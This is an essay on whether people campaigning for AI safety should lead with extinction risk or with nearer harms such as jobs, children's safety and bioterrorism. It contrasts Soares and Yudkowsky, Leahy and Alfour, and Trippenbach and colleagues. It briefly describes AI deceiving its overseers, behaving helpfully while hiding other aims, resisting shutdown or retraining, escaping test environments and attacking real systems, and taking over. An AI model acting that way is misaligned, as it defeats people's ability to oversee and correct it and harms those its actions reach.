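# Arguing for AI safety with the reasons that persuade or the reasons one holds

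## What it means to lead with a reason that is not your own

People who campaign for AI safety usually have more than one reason. Some mainly fear that advanced AI will escape human control and kill everyone. Many of them still lead with another concern, such as lost jobs, harm to children, bioterrorism or competition with China, because they expect audiences to receive it better. Others in the movement think this is dishonest or self-defeating, and the two sides have argued about it publicly since at least 2023.

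A hypothetical advocate has half an hour with a lawmaker. She thinks AI is more likely than not to kill everyone within a few decades, and she left a good job because of this. In the meeting, she says that a chatbot that can explain a biology textbook may soon be able to coach a terrorist through making a pathogen, so the law should require developers to test every powerful model before release. She believes all of this. The lawmaker leaves thinking that he has met someone who worries about bioterrorism.

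She is fictional, but Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes a similar scene in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern anyone raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had a much bigger worry, that AI could improve itself until it wiped out humanity, and he thought this process could start in as little as three years. (Soares appears to describe the same dinner in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, but there the guests bring up AI-assisted terrorists instead.) This is a single anecdote about an unnamed official, and it supports Soares's side of the argument, but it gives a first-hand account of the practice.

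An advocate's *actual reason* is the one that motivates them, without which they would not campaign or would campaign for something else. A *secondary reason* is one they believe to be true but that does not motivate them. The *lead argument* is whichever they present first, and in a short meeting it may be the only one the audience hears. The woman in the lawmaker's office is motivated by the risk of extinction, but she leads with bioterrorism, a secondary reason. "Secondary" describes only her motives, so bioterrorism could still be an excellent reason for the law she wants.

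### What the advocate is afraid of

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the people meant to oversee them and nobody can stop or correct them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, links such scenarios to systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. Those who think extinction likely add an argument about motives, which Soares discusses on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Developers train AI systems rather than programming their aims directly, and training can leave a system with aims that nobody intended. Evolution similarly selected for offspring but left people with a sweet tooth and an interest in contraception.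 Present methods of correction may reach only the surface, so that a system behaves helpfully while having other aims. Such a system has a reason to stop people from switching it off or rewriting it, since either would keep it from pursuing those aims. If it is also far more capable than people (a *superintelligence*), it achieves those aims, and nothing in them requires that humans survive.

People differ in how far they accept this argument. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky think that if companies build superintelligence, everyone will die. Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, in *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* (2023), put the chance at more than 10% unless progress towards human-level AI stops. ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, another summary of the same expert report, describes loss of control as hypothesised, while Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential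 Risk* treats extinction by a rogue superintelligence as possible but unlikely. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, which Andrew Ng quotes in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories, according to *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't…*, included the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

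### Five practices that look alike

People who argue over what the advocate did misunderstand each other from the start because they have different acts in mind. They could mean any of at least five, and hardly anyone objects to all of them.

She could have kept her actual reason and translated it out of jargon. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends this, suggesting "human extinction" in place of "existential risk" and "keeping AIs under human control" in place of "AI alignment". She could then say that many experts expect AIs far smarter than people before long, and that there is a good chance we will not be able to control what they do. A lawmaker who heard that would know why she came. The guide stretches the idea somewhat when it suggests that worries about unemployment are often worries about losing control over one's life, and so lead naturally to talk of human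 disempowerment. That may be right for some people, but a person afraid for their salary has not mentioned disempowerment, and an advocate who insists on hearing it has started to replace one reason with another.

She could also have begun with the terrorist and reached extinction before the half-hour was up. A technology founder new to the field argues in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) that the conversation should start with the visible harm and end with a fuller picture. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the general public, told the publication Transformer, for *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), that his "primary concern is x-risk" (existential risk) but that the movement has to "take side roads to get to the destination". This approach depends on getting to extinction in the end. If the meeting ends early, or the medium is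 a thirty-second advertisement, the audience hears only about the visible harm, and to them this looks the same as leaving extinction out.

She did leave it out. Leahy and Alfour set down the reasoning they kept hearing from people in her position. These people held that stopping AI progress would be best but is infeasible, so they should push for what is feasible. Claiming an extreme belief would damage their credibility on the feasible things, so they should be tactical while avoiding outright lies. An advocate can also end up leading with other reasons through less calculation. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a dialogue between Olivia Jimenez and Oliver Habryka, Jimenez, who had moved to Washington, says that AI takeover takes a long time to explain, with many steps between it and the policy she is recommending. So she is often tempted to mention it briefly and then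 talk about foreign adversaries, terrorists and bioweapons. Even that brief mention would make her slightly more candid than the woman in the lawmaker's office.

Suppose the lawmaker had asked her, as she stood up to go, whether she was one of those people who think AI will kill us all, and she had laughed and said no. That would be denial, even without an elaborate lie. Jimenez says she dislikes it when someone who considers catastrophe overwhelmingly likely tells people that there is "some chance" of it. Habryka describes a harder case, in which a senator asked a witness how likely apocalyptic risks from AI were and how soon they might come, and the witness said he did not know. Habryka took the answer for evasion, but the witness may have been telling the truth. Many people who worry about these risks have no number for them, and an outsider has little evidence for distinguishing real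 uncertainty from evasion.

The remaining practice is arguing from a claim one thinks false or weak. Soares lists the water that cools data centres among the topics people have proposed raising instead of extinction. A secondary reason is still one the advocate believes, so an advocate who complains about water use she thinks trivial is not leading with a secondary reason. The case is less clear when the claim is weak, meaning she accepts the figures but would never herself regard them as grounds for regulating AI. Soares suspects that audiences notice, because such arguments come out slightly "off" for the same reasons the speaker ranked them low.

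Much of the disagreement is about omission. Jimenez dislikes downplaying, but she is unsure whether it is wrong to leave existential risk out of meetings where the gap in background is too wide, though she "leans fine". Leahy and Alfour are stricter, because they consider it lying to hide a belief in a way that predictably misleads.

### A test for finding the actual reason

One question does a good deal to sort these cases. If someone solved the stated problem tomorrow, would the advocate still want the policy?

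Yudkowsky's essay *Is That Your True Rejection?* discusses people who dismissed his ideas because he had no PhD. By the "true reason" he means whatever actually decided the matter, as opposed to the best reason a person could offer afterwards. His evidence is a case in which the stated obstacle was removed. Critics told Eric Drexler to come back with a doctorate and technical details for his vision of nanotechnology. He spent six years producing both, and as far as Yudkowsky had heard, the critics did not change their minds. Yudkowsky is hardly a neutral observer of people who reject unusual ideas, but his reasoning holds regardless. One can equally ask people who support a position whether the reason they give is the one that persuaded them.

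If every company that makes DNA to order began screening its orders perfectly tomorrow, and vaccines followed any outbreak within days, bioterrorism would no longer be much of a reason for the testing law. The advocate would still want the law, so bioterrorism was not what moved her. But she would probably want a different version of it, in which testers look less for knowledge of pathogens and more for signs that a model deceives its overseers or resists shutdown. The difference between the two versions is a fair measure of what her lead argument left out. If instead someone proved that AI could never escape human control, she would go back to her old job, which shows that her own reason is the risk of losing that control.

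But the result depends on how one imagines the solution. Suppose developers had instead made every model refuse to help with pathogens, however cleverly users tried to trick it. Developers who can do that have learned to control their systems rather well, so her fear of extinction should shrink along with her fear of terrorists. If she then loses interest in the law, nobody can tell which fear had made her support it.

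People with several sufficient reasons pose a more serious difficulty for the test. A former biodefence official might think the risk from pathogens is enough to justify the testing law, and that the risk of extinction is also enough. He would still want the law without either one, so a naive reading of the test would treat whichever reason he states as irrelevant, even though it would be sufficient by itself. Under a strict reading of the definition, he would have no actual reason at all, which cannot be right; it makes more sense to say that he has two. A lawmaker who hears one of them has a true but partial account of why he came. A reader's comment under *Is that your true rejection?* raises the opposite problem, that many considerations may add up to a judgement without any single one being decisive. Removing one then weakens the advocate's support only a little, so the test's question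 has no yes or no answer.

Writers on religion and politics discussed this problem long before the debate about AI. A believer may hold that murder should be a crime because the Bible forbids it. Asking her how she would feel about murder if the Bible did not forbid it "assumes a world you can scarcely imagine", as FindLaw's *Evangelicals debate a broadened agenda* puts it. The philosopher Robert Audi, in *Religious Values, Political Action, and Civic Discourse* (2000), asks something more manageable of religious citizens. They should not support a law that restricts people's conduct unless they have, and are willing to offer, an adequate secular reason for it, though they may also hold and voice a religious one. By analogy, the advocate would satisfy Audi's principle if bioterrorism were by itself an adequate ground for her law, whatever other reasons she had. Audi's principle concerns whether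 the offered reason is enough to justify the policy, whereas the counterfactual test concerns whether it moves the person offering it, and a reason can do either without the other.

### Which arguments, and for whom

People arguing for AI safety often lead with one of four arguments. The argument from jobs is that AI will put large numbers of people out of work. The argument from children is that chatbots have encouraged some teenagers towards suicide. It is the most prominent of the arguments that rest on *proximate harms* (harms people can see now or soon in their own lives). The argument from bioweapons is that AI will give terrorists abilities that only a few experts now have. The argument from China is that a hostile power could steal or misuse powerful AI, so governments need to monitor it, although opponents of regulation invoke China too.

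None of these arguments is used only by people who privately fear something else. Fox News' *AI risks to kids, workers rising faster than regulation, new group warns* (2026) reports that the Alliance for a Better Future opened its launch with a video of parents testifying to Congress about children whom AI chatbots had harmed. Nothing in the article suggests that the group's concern for children stands in for another worry. It is harder to infer the signatories' reasons from a joint letter. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes a letter to President Trump that asked for mandatory safety testing, citing bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure. Its signatories included Stephen Bannon, dozens of pastors and regional activists, and a member of the Future of Life Institute, which has pushed for AI regulation for years. The signatories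 of such a letter share a lead argument, but each may have a different reason for signing.

What an advocate owes may also depend on who is listening. The public mostly meets a slogan or a short clip, and nobody expects a full list of motives on a placard, but few people who see one will get to ask a question. Lawmakers can ask, and they are used to visitors who bring only their most convenient reason. But they draft laws to fit the problem as they understand it, so a misunderstanding can end up in the statute. Advocates may also overestimate how much lawmakers need to be shielded from the subject. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026), repeats Soares's account of a meeting planned with one member of Congress at which about six turned up, asking how much time was left. Mowshowitz also reproduces polling by David Shor in which 64% of voters thought it at least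 somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

Recruits have the strongest claim to know a campaign's full reasons, because they may give it years of their working lives. Someone who joined out of concern about jobs, and then finds that every strategic decision is based on the risk of extinction, has a complaint that a passer-by who took a leaflet does not. Habryka objects to a related practice, in which people recruit for policy posts in Washington and ask the recruits to keep quiet about how well they all know one another.

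### Three positions and four questions

Soares and Yudkowsky hold that advocates should state the reason that moves them, plainly and without embarrassment. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, hold that advocates should start from harms people already feel, because this mobilises the public, and policymakers respond to the public. Jimenez, in the dialogue with Habryka, comes closest to a third view, that an advocate with several honest reasons may choose whichever is "inferentially closest and still true".

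The positions overlap more than their titles suggest. Soares is happy for an advocate to tell a senator that he need not agree, and to work with him wherever their interests coincide. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* insists that the danger is real and praises campaigners who put it directly to members of parliament. They disagree on four questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Is it dishonest to leave out one's actual reason if everything one says is true? Which arguments persuade people, and what do they persuade them to do? Does a policy won by arguing one reason deal with the danger behind the other? How much does it harm the advocate, and everyone who works alongside her, when the unstated reason comes to light?

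## The case for saying what you believe

In October 2023, Leahy and Alfour criticised tactical advocates who try to protect their credibility by asking only for what seems feasible. These advocates believe that a call to stop AI progress lies outside the *Overton window*, the range of proposals people can make in public and still seem respectable.

Leahy and Alfour call hiding one's real beliefs lying, and they also think it is bad strategy. An advocate who does it treats the Overton window as something outside her control, when it consists largely of what she and her colleagues are willing to say. They tell anyone who feels stuck in it that "YOU ARE the Overton window".

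### How one person's silence raises the price for the next

Suppose five experts brief the same committee on different days, and all five privately think AI development should stop. An expert who says so gains 5 points, because the committee might take the idea seriously. That expert also loses 8 points in credibility if nobody else says it, and 2 fewer for every other expert who does.

| Experts who say "stop" | Cost to each speaker | Net result for each speaker |
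|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −3 |
| 2 | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 |
| 4 | 2 | +3 |
| 5 | 0 | +5 |

An expert who expects the others to keep quiet compares 5 with 8 and recommends testing instead. The other four do the same. All five end up with nothing, although each would have been 5 better off if everyone had spoken. No expert can fix this alone, but three acting together could, because once three have spoken, the other two gain by joining in.

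The problem is also worse than the table shows. After hearing five experts recommend testing, the committee reasonably concludes that experts think testing is enough. A sixth witness who asks for a stop then has to contradict an apparent consensus, so she presumably loses more than 8.

Leahy and Alfour describe being that sixth witness. They were repeatedly told that they held a minority view within AI safety, and they blamed colleagues who were publicly enthusiastic about *responsible scaling policies*, under which a company keeps building more powerful models but promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's organisation, presented its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used such a policy to cast a moratorium as the most extreme version of an already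 extreme position. This gave the companies a ready answer whenever Leahy and Alfour called for a stop.

They propose that respected people speak out first. They imagine ARC and the funder Open Philanthropy announcing that in a sane world all such progress would stop. Safety staff at the companies would repeat it, followed by the company heads who agree. Joe Collman, in a comment reproduced in *AI 35 Responsible Scaling Policies*, wanted everyone with significant influence on policy to know that people believe this is a good solution, whether or not it is feasible yet.

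Leahy and Alfour admit that whoever speaks first will suffer for it in the short term. A conditional promise might avoid that. Marchers in San Francisco in July 2026 demanded that the head of every major AI lab commit to pausing if all the other major labs credibly did the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, says he joined because he admired this demand, though he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. The five experts could similarly sign a statement that nobody publishes until at least three of them have signed.

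This argument assumes that the quiet experts privately agree with the outspoken ones, and some of them denied it. Leahy and Alfour had called Christiano's silence the loudest. He replied beneath their essay that he did not think he had ever hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk of catastrophe, but he usually added that this looked costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to need clearer evidence of danger. He had also been open about the danger, though he had not endorsed Leahy and Alfour's remedy. Around the same time, the campaign group ControlAI had a truck circling Parliament Square in London with a video of him putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% and the overall chance of doom at 50%.

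Another commenter, who was friendly with many of the groups under attack, doubted that they held the belief the essay attributed to them. They thought that scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator enforced them well. A worthwhile pause would mean asking chipmakers to mostly shut down, which is different from asking AI companies to wait.

If three of the five experts think this way, the committee has understood them correctly and there is nothing to coordinate. Leahy and Alfour say that most people fumble when challenged to state their beliefs publicly. Fumbling could mean that someone is hiding a belief, or that their real view takes ten minutes to explain.

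### What Soares means by courage

Soares reached a similar position through dinners and meetings with officials. He published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* in June 2025, while asking readers to pre-order *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He argues that listeners are more likely to treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He also thinks advocates underrate their side's authority. Nobel laureates, the heads of AI labs and the most cited researchers in the field say there is a real problem, so an advocate can ask a dismissive listener what he knows that these experts don't.

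Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of what someone says rather than the tone. He gave examples in the comments beneath the essay. Saying "I'm not talking about a tiny risk" is courageous if the speaker believes it. So is a lab employee's admission that all AI companies should ideally shut down, but that he is building the technology because he expects to do it better than the next person. Saying "We can all agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons" is not courageous when the speaker's pressing worry is superintelligence. Nor is telling someone to care about AI even if the chance of disaster is very small, when the speaker thinks the chance is substantial. Soares objects even to the word "risks". He writes that if a car is heading for a cliff, a passenger who suggests talking about "gravity risks" is being a bit cowardly.

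People can follow Soares's advice without accepting the claim in his book's title. One commenter, who rejects the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, agreed with him about shame and suggested that people find a position they do have the courage to state. That could be that the threat is real and society should do more about it. For others, a candid answer has to be a qualified one. Another reader put the risk closer to 25% and said he could not honestly announce that the race should simply stop. He compared the situation to Iran under the Shah, where leftists were right that the regime was intolerable but wrong to be confident about what would follow it.

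Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected to treating the danger as obvious. He argued that listeners who don't find it obvious will wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and will feel less free to say "why do you think that?" He would state his concerns plainly and signal which parts he expects people to find hard to accept. Soares replied that nobody should fake obviousness or condescend. He was thinking of advocates who get so absorbed in whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they seem only to dither when an official asks how bad things look. He suggested they could say instead that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. Shlegeris doubted that he knew anyone who dithered for that reason.

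Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, thought Soares had not gone far enough. He argued that if the AI industry is endangering everyone's children, advocates who will not call the people in it evil look as though they do not believe their own warnings. Soares had made much the same argument about advocates who make mild demands. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that he took the risk seriously, that he doubted the tactic would deter people like him, and that the thread's comparisons with Nazis did not make him want to talk to the people making them. As moderator, Soares let the discussion of courage stand and warned against arguing over who is evil. An advocate can be frank about why she wants a law without publicly judging everyone who works at the companies, but Soares's essay offers no rule for how frank to be.

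### Whether audiences notice

In the online supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky give four arguments against leading with other issues. The first is that if an argument sounds "off" to a listener, she concludes that the speaker is either confused or holding something back. Either way, the speaker looks like a poor ally and an unreliable source of information.

Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had advised friends who were drafting the bill to name the threat of extinction and write strong rules. He now thinks the bill's mildness gave opponents reason to be suspicious, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said such regulation would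 put America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the incumbents. In Soares's reading, both men saw the bill as an attempt by established companies to capture the regulator of a normal industry.

One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that the bill was slightly too controversial and might have survived if they had watered it down further. Soares concedes that the evidence fitted both views. Cruz and Vance made complaints that politicians make about almost any regulation, and neither mentioned a hidden motive. A mild bill doesn't have to look suspicious, either. One commenter pointed out that politicians often see people who are alarmed about climate change demand an end to most emissions and still support subsidies for solar power.

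Soares and Shlegeris disagree partly about what SB 1047 was for. Soares recalls telling the drafters that candour would make the bill less likely to pass but better for the wider conversation, though he admits that hindsight may be affecting his memory. Shlegeris thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and could not see who it would have won over. He also thought the bill as written would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover. Soares answered that the bill did harm by suggesting that annual reports could deal with the problem, and by hardening politicians in both parties against regulation.

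The detection argument seems strongest when the stated reason doesn't fit the demand. If the woman in the lawmaker's office cites bioterrorism and asks for tests of what models know about pathogens, her reason fits her request. But if she cites bioterrorism and asks for tests of whether models resist shutdown, a sharp listener will want to know why.

### Whether candour goes down well

The supplement's next argument is that the concealment is probably unnecessary. The best-known evidence is the dinner at which an elected official went further than his guests. In the comments, Soares dates the dinner to late 2024, before that winter's AI releases changed the conversation in Washington. The other guests told Soares afterwards that they were surprised, and he says they have been more candid at later meetings, with good results as far as he can tell.

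The official already held his view before anyone at the table argued for it. The story therefore shows that the guests had misjudged him, but not whether candour changes minds. Some of Soares's critics suspect that officials say what they think their supporters want to hear. This official went well beyond anything the guests had said, so he was not echoing them, but he knew they were worried about AI and could have guessed what they wanted to hear. Others cannot check the account because Soares cannot share the details of these dinners.

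Soares describes how he and Yudkowsky sought endorsements for the book, including who did not give them. They wrote to celebrities they did not know, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few replied. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. They approached only about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Nearly all the people with whom they had some remote connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, responded warmly. The drafter of SB 1047 who had disagreed with Soares said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their own model of the Overton window.

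Five out of seven is impressive for a book with that title. It is weaker evidence about meetings with lawmakers, because endorsers can read the whole book and don't have to vote on anything, and an endorsement need not mean agreement. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general, who said he was sceptical that AI's current path leads to extinction but still wanted prudent steps against the worst case. Bernanke called the book a compelling account of the risks, which is a weaker claim than that everyone will die. A LessWrong curator who featured the essay found its argument "only moderately convincing", because it depended so much on how the blurbs were gathered, and asked for proper research into which messages work on which audiences.

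The book also drew reactions that its authors had not solicited for the cover. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that the forecaster Peter Wildeford found the book's central claims overconfident but also called it "a much-needed missing piece". Shlegeris liked it far more than he had expected and was a strong fan of its first two parts. Both men already worried about AI, but their reactions show that a blunt claim can earn respect from people who think it goes too far.

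A harder problem is that Soares recommends two things at once, saying the frightening thing and saying it without shame. If someone does both and the meeting goes well, nobody can tell which mattered. Shlegeris argued that the dinner is evidence about which beliefs go over well, but not about how to express them. Separating the two would take at least four kinds of meeting, with a confident speaker and a hesitant one each leading with extinction in one meeting and bioterrorism in another. If the confident speaker did equally well with both topics, the lesson would be to speak confidently, whichever argument one leads with.

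Shlegeris also doubted that candour had moved Washington, and attributed the shift almost entirely to AI becoming more capable. Soares thought this explained only part of it. Congressional staff had been receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, which is why he proposed the book to Yudkowsky, and he credited blunt advocates with much of the change since then. But a commenter who had worked on a report written mostly in 2023 recalled heavy resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level AI). By 2025, the commenter said, whole government offices took the subject seriously. This account supports Soares's advice for 2025 and his critics' caution about 2023, and the drafter of SB 1047 had made the same reservation.

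One account seems to show plain explanation changing an official's mind. According to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, someone asked a woman to explain AI risk to a state senator. She had not known that states had senators, and she worked out her pitch in the car. A few months later she heard that he had taken it to heart and was looking for ways to help. By this account, their conversation was part of the origin of SB 1047, a bill that Soares considers too timid.

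### Remedies and time

The remaining two arguments depend less on how audiences react. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism will not stop anyone from building superintelligence. They grant that the issues overlap somewhat and that advocates can build support where they do. The amount of overlap depends on the particular law.

Soares and Yudkowsky also say there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones. Heads of AI labs were predicting that AI would do research better than humans within one to four years, and Soares and Yudkowsky did not know that these predictions were wrong. But a short deadline does not obviously favour candour. If only a year or two remains, an advocate might do better with an argument that lawmakers already accept. The deadline counts against the gradual approach only if people move slowly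 or never get past the familiar problems.

A commenter on Soares's essay, who had spent about a year at PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, at first expected that people who joined for other reasons would later come to worry about extinction, as people who turn vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case. Recruiting them proved harder than expected. The organisers of a Facebook group called "Artists Against Generative AI", with 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Campaigns on copyright got little attention. The commenter now wants every campaign to lead with the risk of extinction, even a protest about something narrower, such as Google DeepMind breaking promises it had made at an AI summit in Seoul.

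This is one person's recollection, and artists may have had their own reasons for ignoring PauseAI. Because they refused the first step, the account is also little evidence of how many people would have gone on to the second. Still, the commenter believed in the ladder at first and seriously tried it, so the account is better evidence than a critic's prediction that the ladder would fail.

### How the strategy has fared since

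Soares and Yudkowsky were encouraged early on. They added a note to the supplement saying that their approach "seems to be paying off more and more", and cited politicians' statements about superintelligence from the summer of 2025. But that June, Soares had written that none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it publicly. Like the five experts, each member was waiting for somebody else to go first.

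Soares tends to read ambiguous signs hopefully. When Senator Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how real the prospect of killer robots was, some of Soares's friends thought Cruz was being dismissive, but Soares thought he was starting to consider the key danger. When Vance said he did not know whether America could pause, because China might not, the friends thought he was set on racing, while Soares was pleased that he had engaged with the question. Soares may be right both times, but if mockery and reluctance both count as progress, it is hard to say what would count as failure.

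By March 2026, one observer thought the subject had faded. The podcast page for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes a public that had heard the warnings, begun using AI to plan children's birthday parties, and "just stopped talking about the end of the world". The guest was Soares, whose book had been out for half a year. The page offers an impression and no measurements, but it suggests that the message was not having overwhelming success.

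He has not softened the message since. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 50% and calls for a halt to the training of general-purpose systems. In Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (September 2026), he explains the book's title with the analogy of a bus heading for a cliff. A tree might catch the bus as it falls, but sensible passengers would stop it before discussing the odds. He names some encouraging signs, including Xi Jinping's remarks about not losing control of the technology and Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause. According to a profile summarized in Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Senate candidate Mallory McMorrow also believes that voters care about existential risk from AI.

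More politicians are evidently willing to raise the subject than in 2023. It is still unclear how much candid advocates contributed to this, because the behavior of AI systems has also supported their case. Soares himself points to recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and attacked real systems. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes someone who found Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022 but did little about them, and who was later "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book. An incident with a swarm of AI agents in 2026 finally made the danger feel real.

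## The case for starting with harms people already feel

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach, Isabella Scala, Jai Bhambra and Rowan Emslie accept that AI could cause human extinction, and they want laws to prevent it. But they think campaigners should begin with harms to jobs and children, because a public that feels strongly about those can push politicians to act. A person can be convinced that AI could cause extinction and still do almost nothing about it for four years. The paper argues that most people are even further from acting, and that repeating the argument about extinction will not bring them closer.

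### From public worry to law

The argument starts from the premise that politicians respond to an issue's *salience*, meaning how high the public ranks it among important problems. Strong rules on AI are popular but not salient, because most people favour them but rank other problems well above AI. When salience is low, elites and institutions mostly settle the outcome, and in the United States in 2025 that meant a rich technology lobby and an administration that wanted to speed AI up. People who make this argument therefore expect policy to move in the industry's favour while the public is quiet.

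This step comes from political science, and most of the research behind it concerns issues other than AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite studies of campaigns on civil rights, climate change and gun rights, and a count of nearly 300 American interest groups that have won a measurable policy change since 1945. A count of successes doesn't show how often campaigns fail. Still, it is hard to dispute the modest claim that politicians pay more attention to issues voters rank highly.

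In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among their concerns. Years of public warnings had not produced a mass movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, and the lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot.

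The authors admit that search figures jump with the news and do not reliably predict whether people will stay involved. For example, a parent who looked up AI regulation that week may not have thought about it again.

In various polls, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's survey, 60% were concerned about what AI would do to relationships and 57% about jobs. So when a pollster raises the subject, people seem about as worried about loss of control as about their work. Anyone who argues for starting with harms people already feel therefore can't claim that the public doesn't care about loss of control, and has to explain why that worry doesn't lead people to act.

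### Three barriers

Their explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to *terror management theory*, people reminded of death defend their existing beliefs and self-esteem, often by dismissing the reminder. The evidence includes the reluctance of people affected by cancer to discuss death even with relatives they trust, and advertising research in which reminders of death made people more resistant to change. The authors infer that a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention and then makes them defensive.

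People are also bad at picturing exponential growth. Something that doubles every month is about 4,000 times bigger after a year, and hardly anyone's first guess is that high. Even educated people who know about this bias underestimate such growth. This matters because many warnings about superintelligence depend on AI helping to build better AI, which then does the same again, faster. *AI 2027* describes such an acceleration and argues that it feels unrealistic to readers who have no intuition for the process.

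The third barrier is that nobody has lived through anything like an AI takeover. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves (the *self-reference effect*). Some films show machines escaping control, but a listener who thinks of *The Terminator* may dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that applying these theories to AI is "inferential" and that they have no direct experimental evidence for it. Some of the applications look weak. The self-reference effect, as they define it, concerns memory, and people who remember a message may still not act on it by, say, signing a petition. The account of death is also hard to reconcile with their own best example. A child's suicide is a reminder of death, yet they think this story grips people more than almost any other. They could reply that the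 theory concerns a person's own death, but a parent who hears that AI may kill everyone will presumably think of their children too.

Their treatment of nuclear war raises the same difficulty. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, with changing public opinion. In a footnote they explain that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That explains why viewers could relate to the film, but not why they were willing to watch a film about mass death and respond to it. Perhaps people turn away from such warnings mostly because they lack a personal reference point, and less because they fear death.

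If so, the case against leading with extinction is weaker in some years than in others. People had reference points for nuclear war because nuclear attacks had already happened. The incident with the swarm of AI agents came several months after the paper. A few more like it might give the wider public the experience it lacked in 2025.

One part of the argument holds even if none of the three theories applies to AI. The authors write that they, like their readers in AI safety, "were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They suspect this makes them unusual, and that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with" such a message. "Incapable" is too strong for the evidence, but people who joined a movement because of one argument are the people it persuaded, so their own experience is a poor guide to how everyone else will respond.

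### What jobs and children offer a campaigner

The same psychology can help campaigners. Parents can imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot even if they have no theory of machine intelligence. Even before the news about Raine, 69% of parents in Seismic's survey worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% worried about a friendship.

The authors also appeal to the *availability heuristic*, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They acknowledge that a vivid case may lead people to overestimate how common such deaths are, and they consider these stories useful "regardless of how common they may be". This should bother an advocate of candour. Even a campaigner who cares only about children could mislead parents about the size of the danger, and would have to give honest figures along with the story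 to avoid doing so.

Worries about work are partly about money, but people in Seismic's focus groups also often talked about respect and being replaceable. Poorer respondents and women were more concerned about AI than others. A separate survey by the communications firm Edelman found that richer people tend to trust institutions more. The authors suggest, based on these findings, that many people see AI as one part of a system that is making their lives less secure. This is a guess, since the first survey was about AI and the second about trust. But it would explain why AI comes up when people talk about employment or their families, even though it ranks so low as a topic by itself.

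When the authors tested messages on Americans, those about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst. But people in the focus groups rarely connected the risk to their jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So a worry that people already feel can lead to as little political action as a worry about extinction. Campaigners still have to show frightened employees what a law could do. They also have to choose the right law, because the authors admit that a campaign about chatbots and children could end in little more than parental controls.

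### Side roads

John Sherman reached a similar strategy without drawing on psychology. He had worked in television and video for decades when a *TIME* article by Yudkowsky persuaded him in 2023 that AI might kill everyone. He told Transformer that colleagues who refuse to take "side roads" are stuck.

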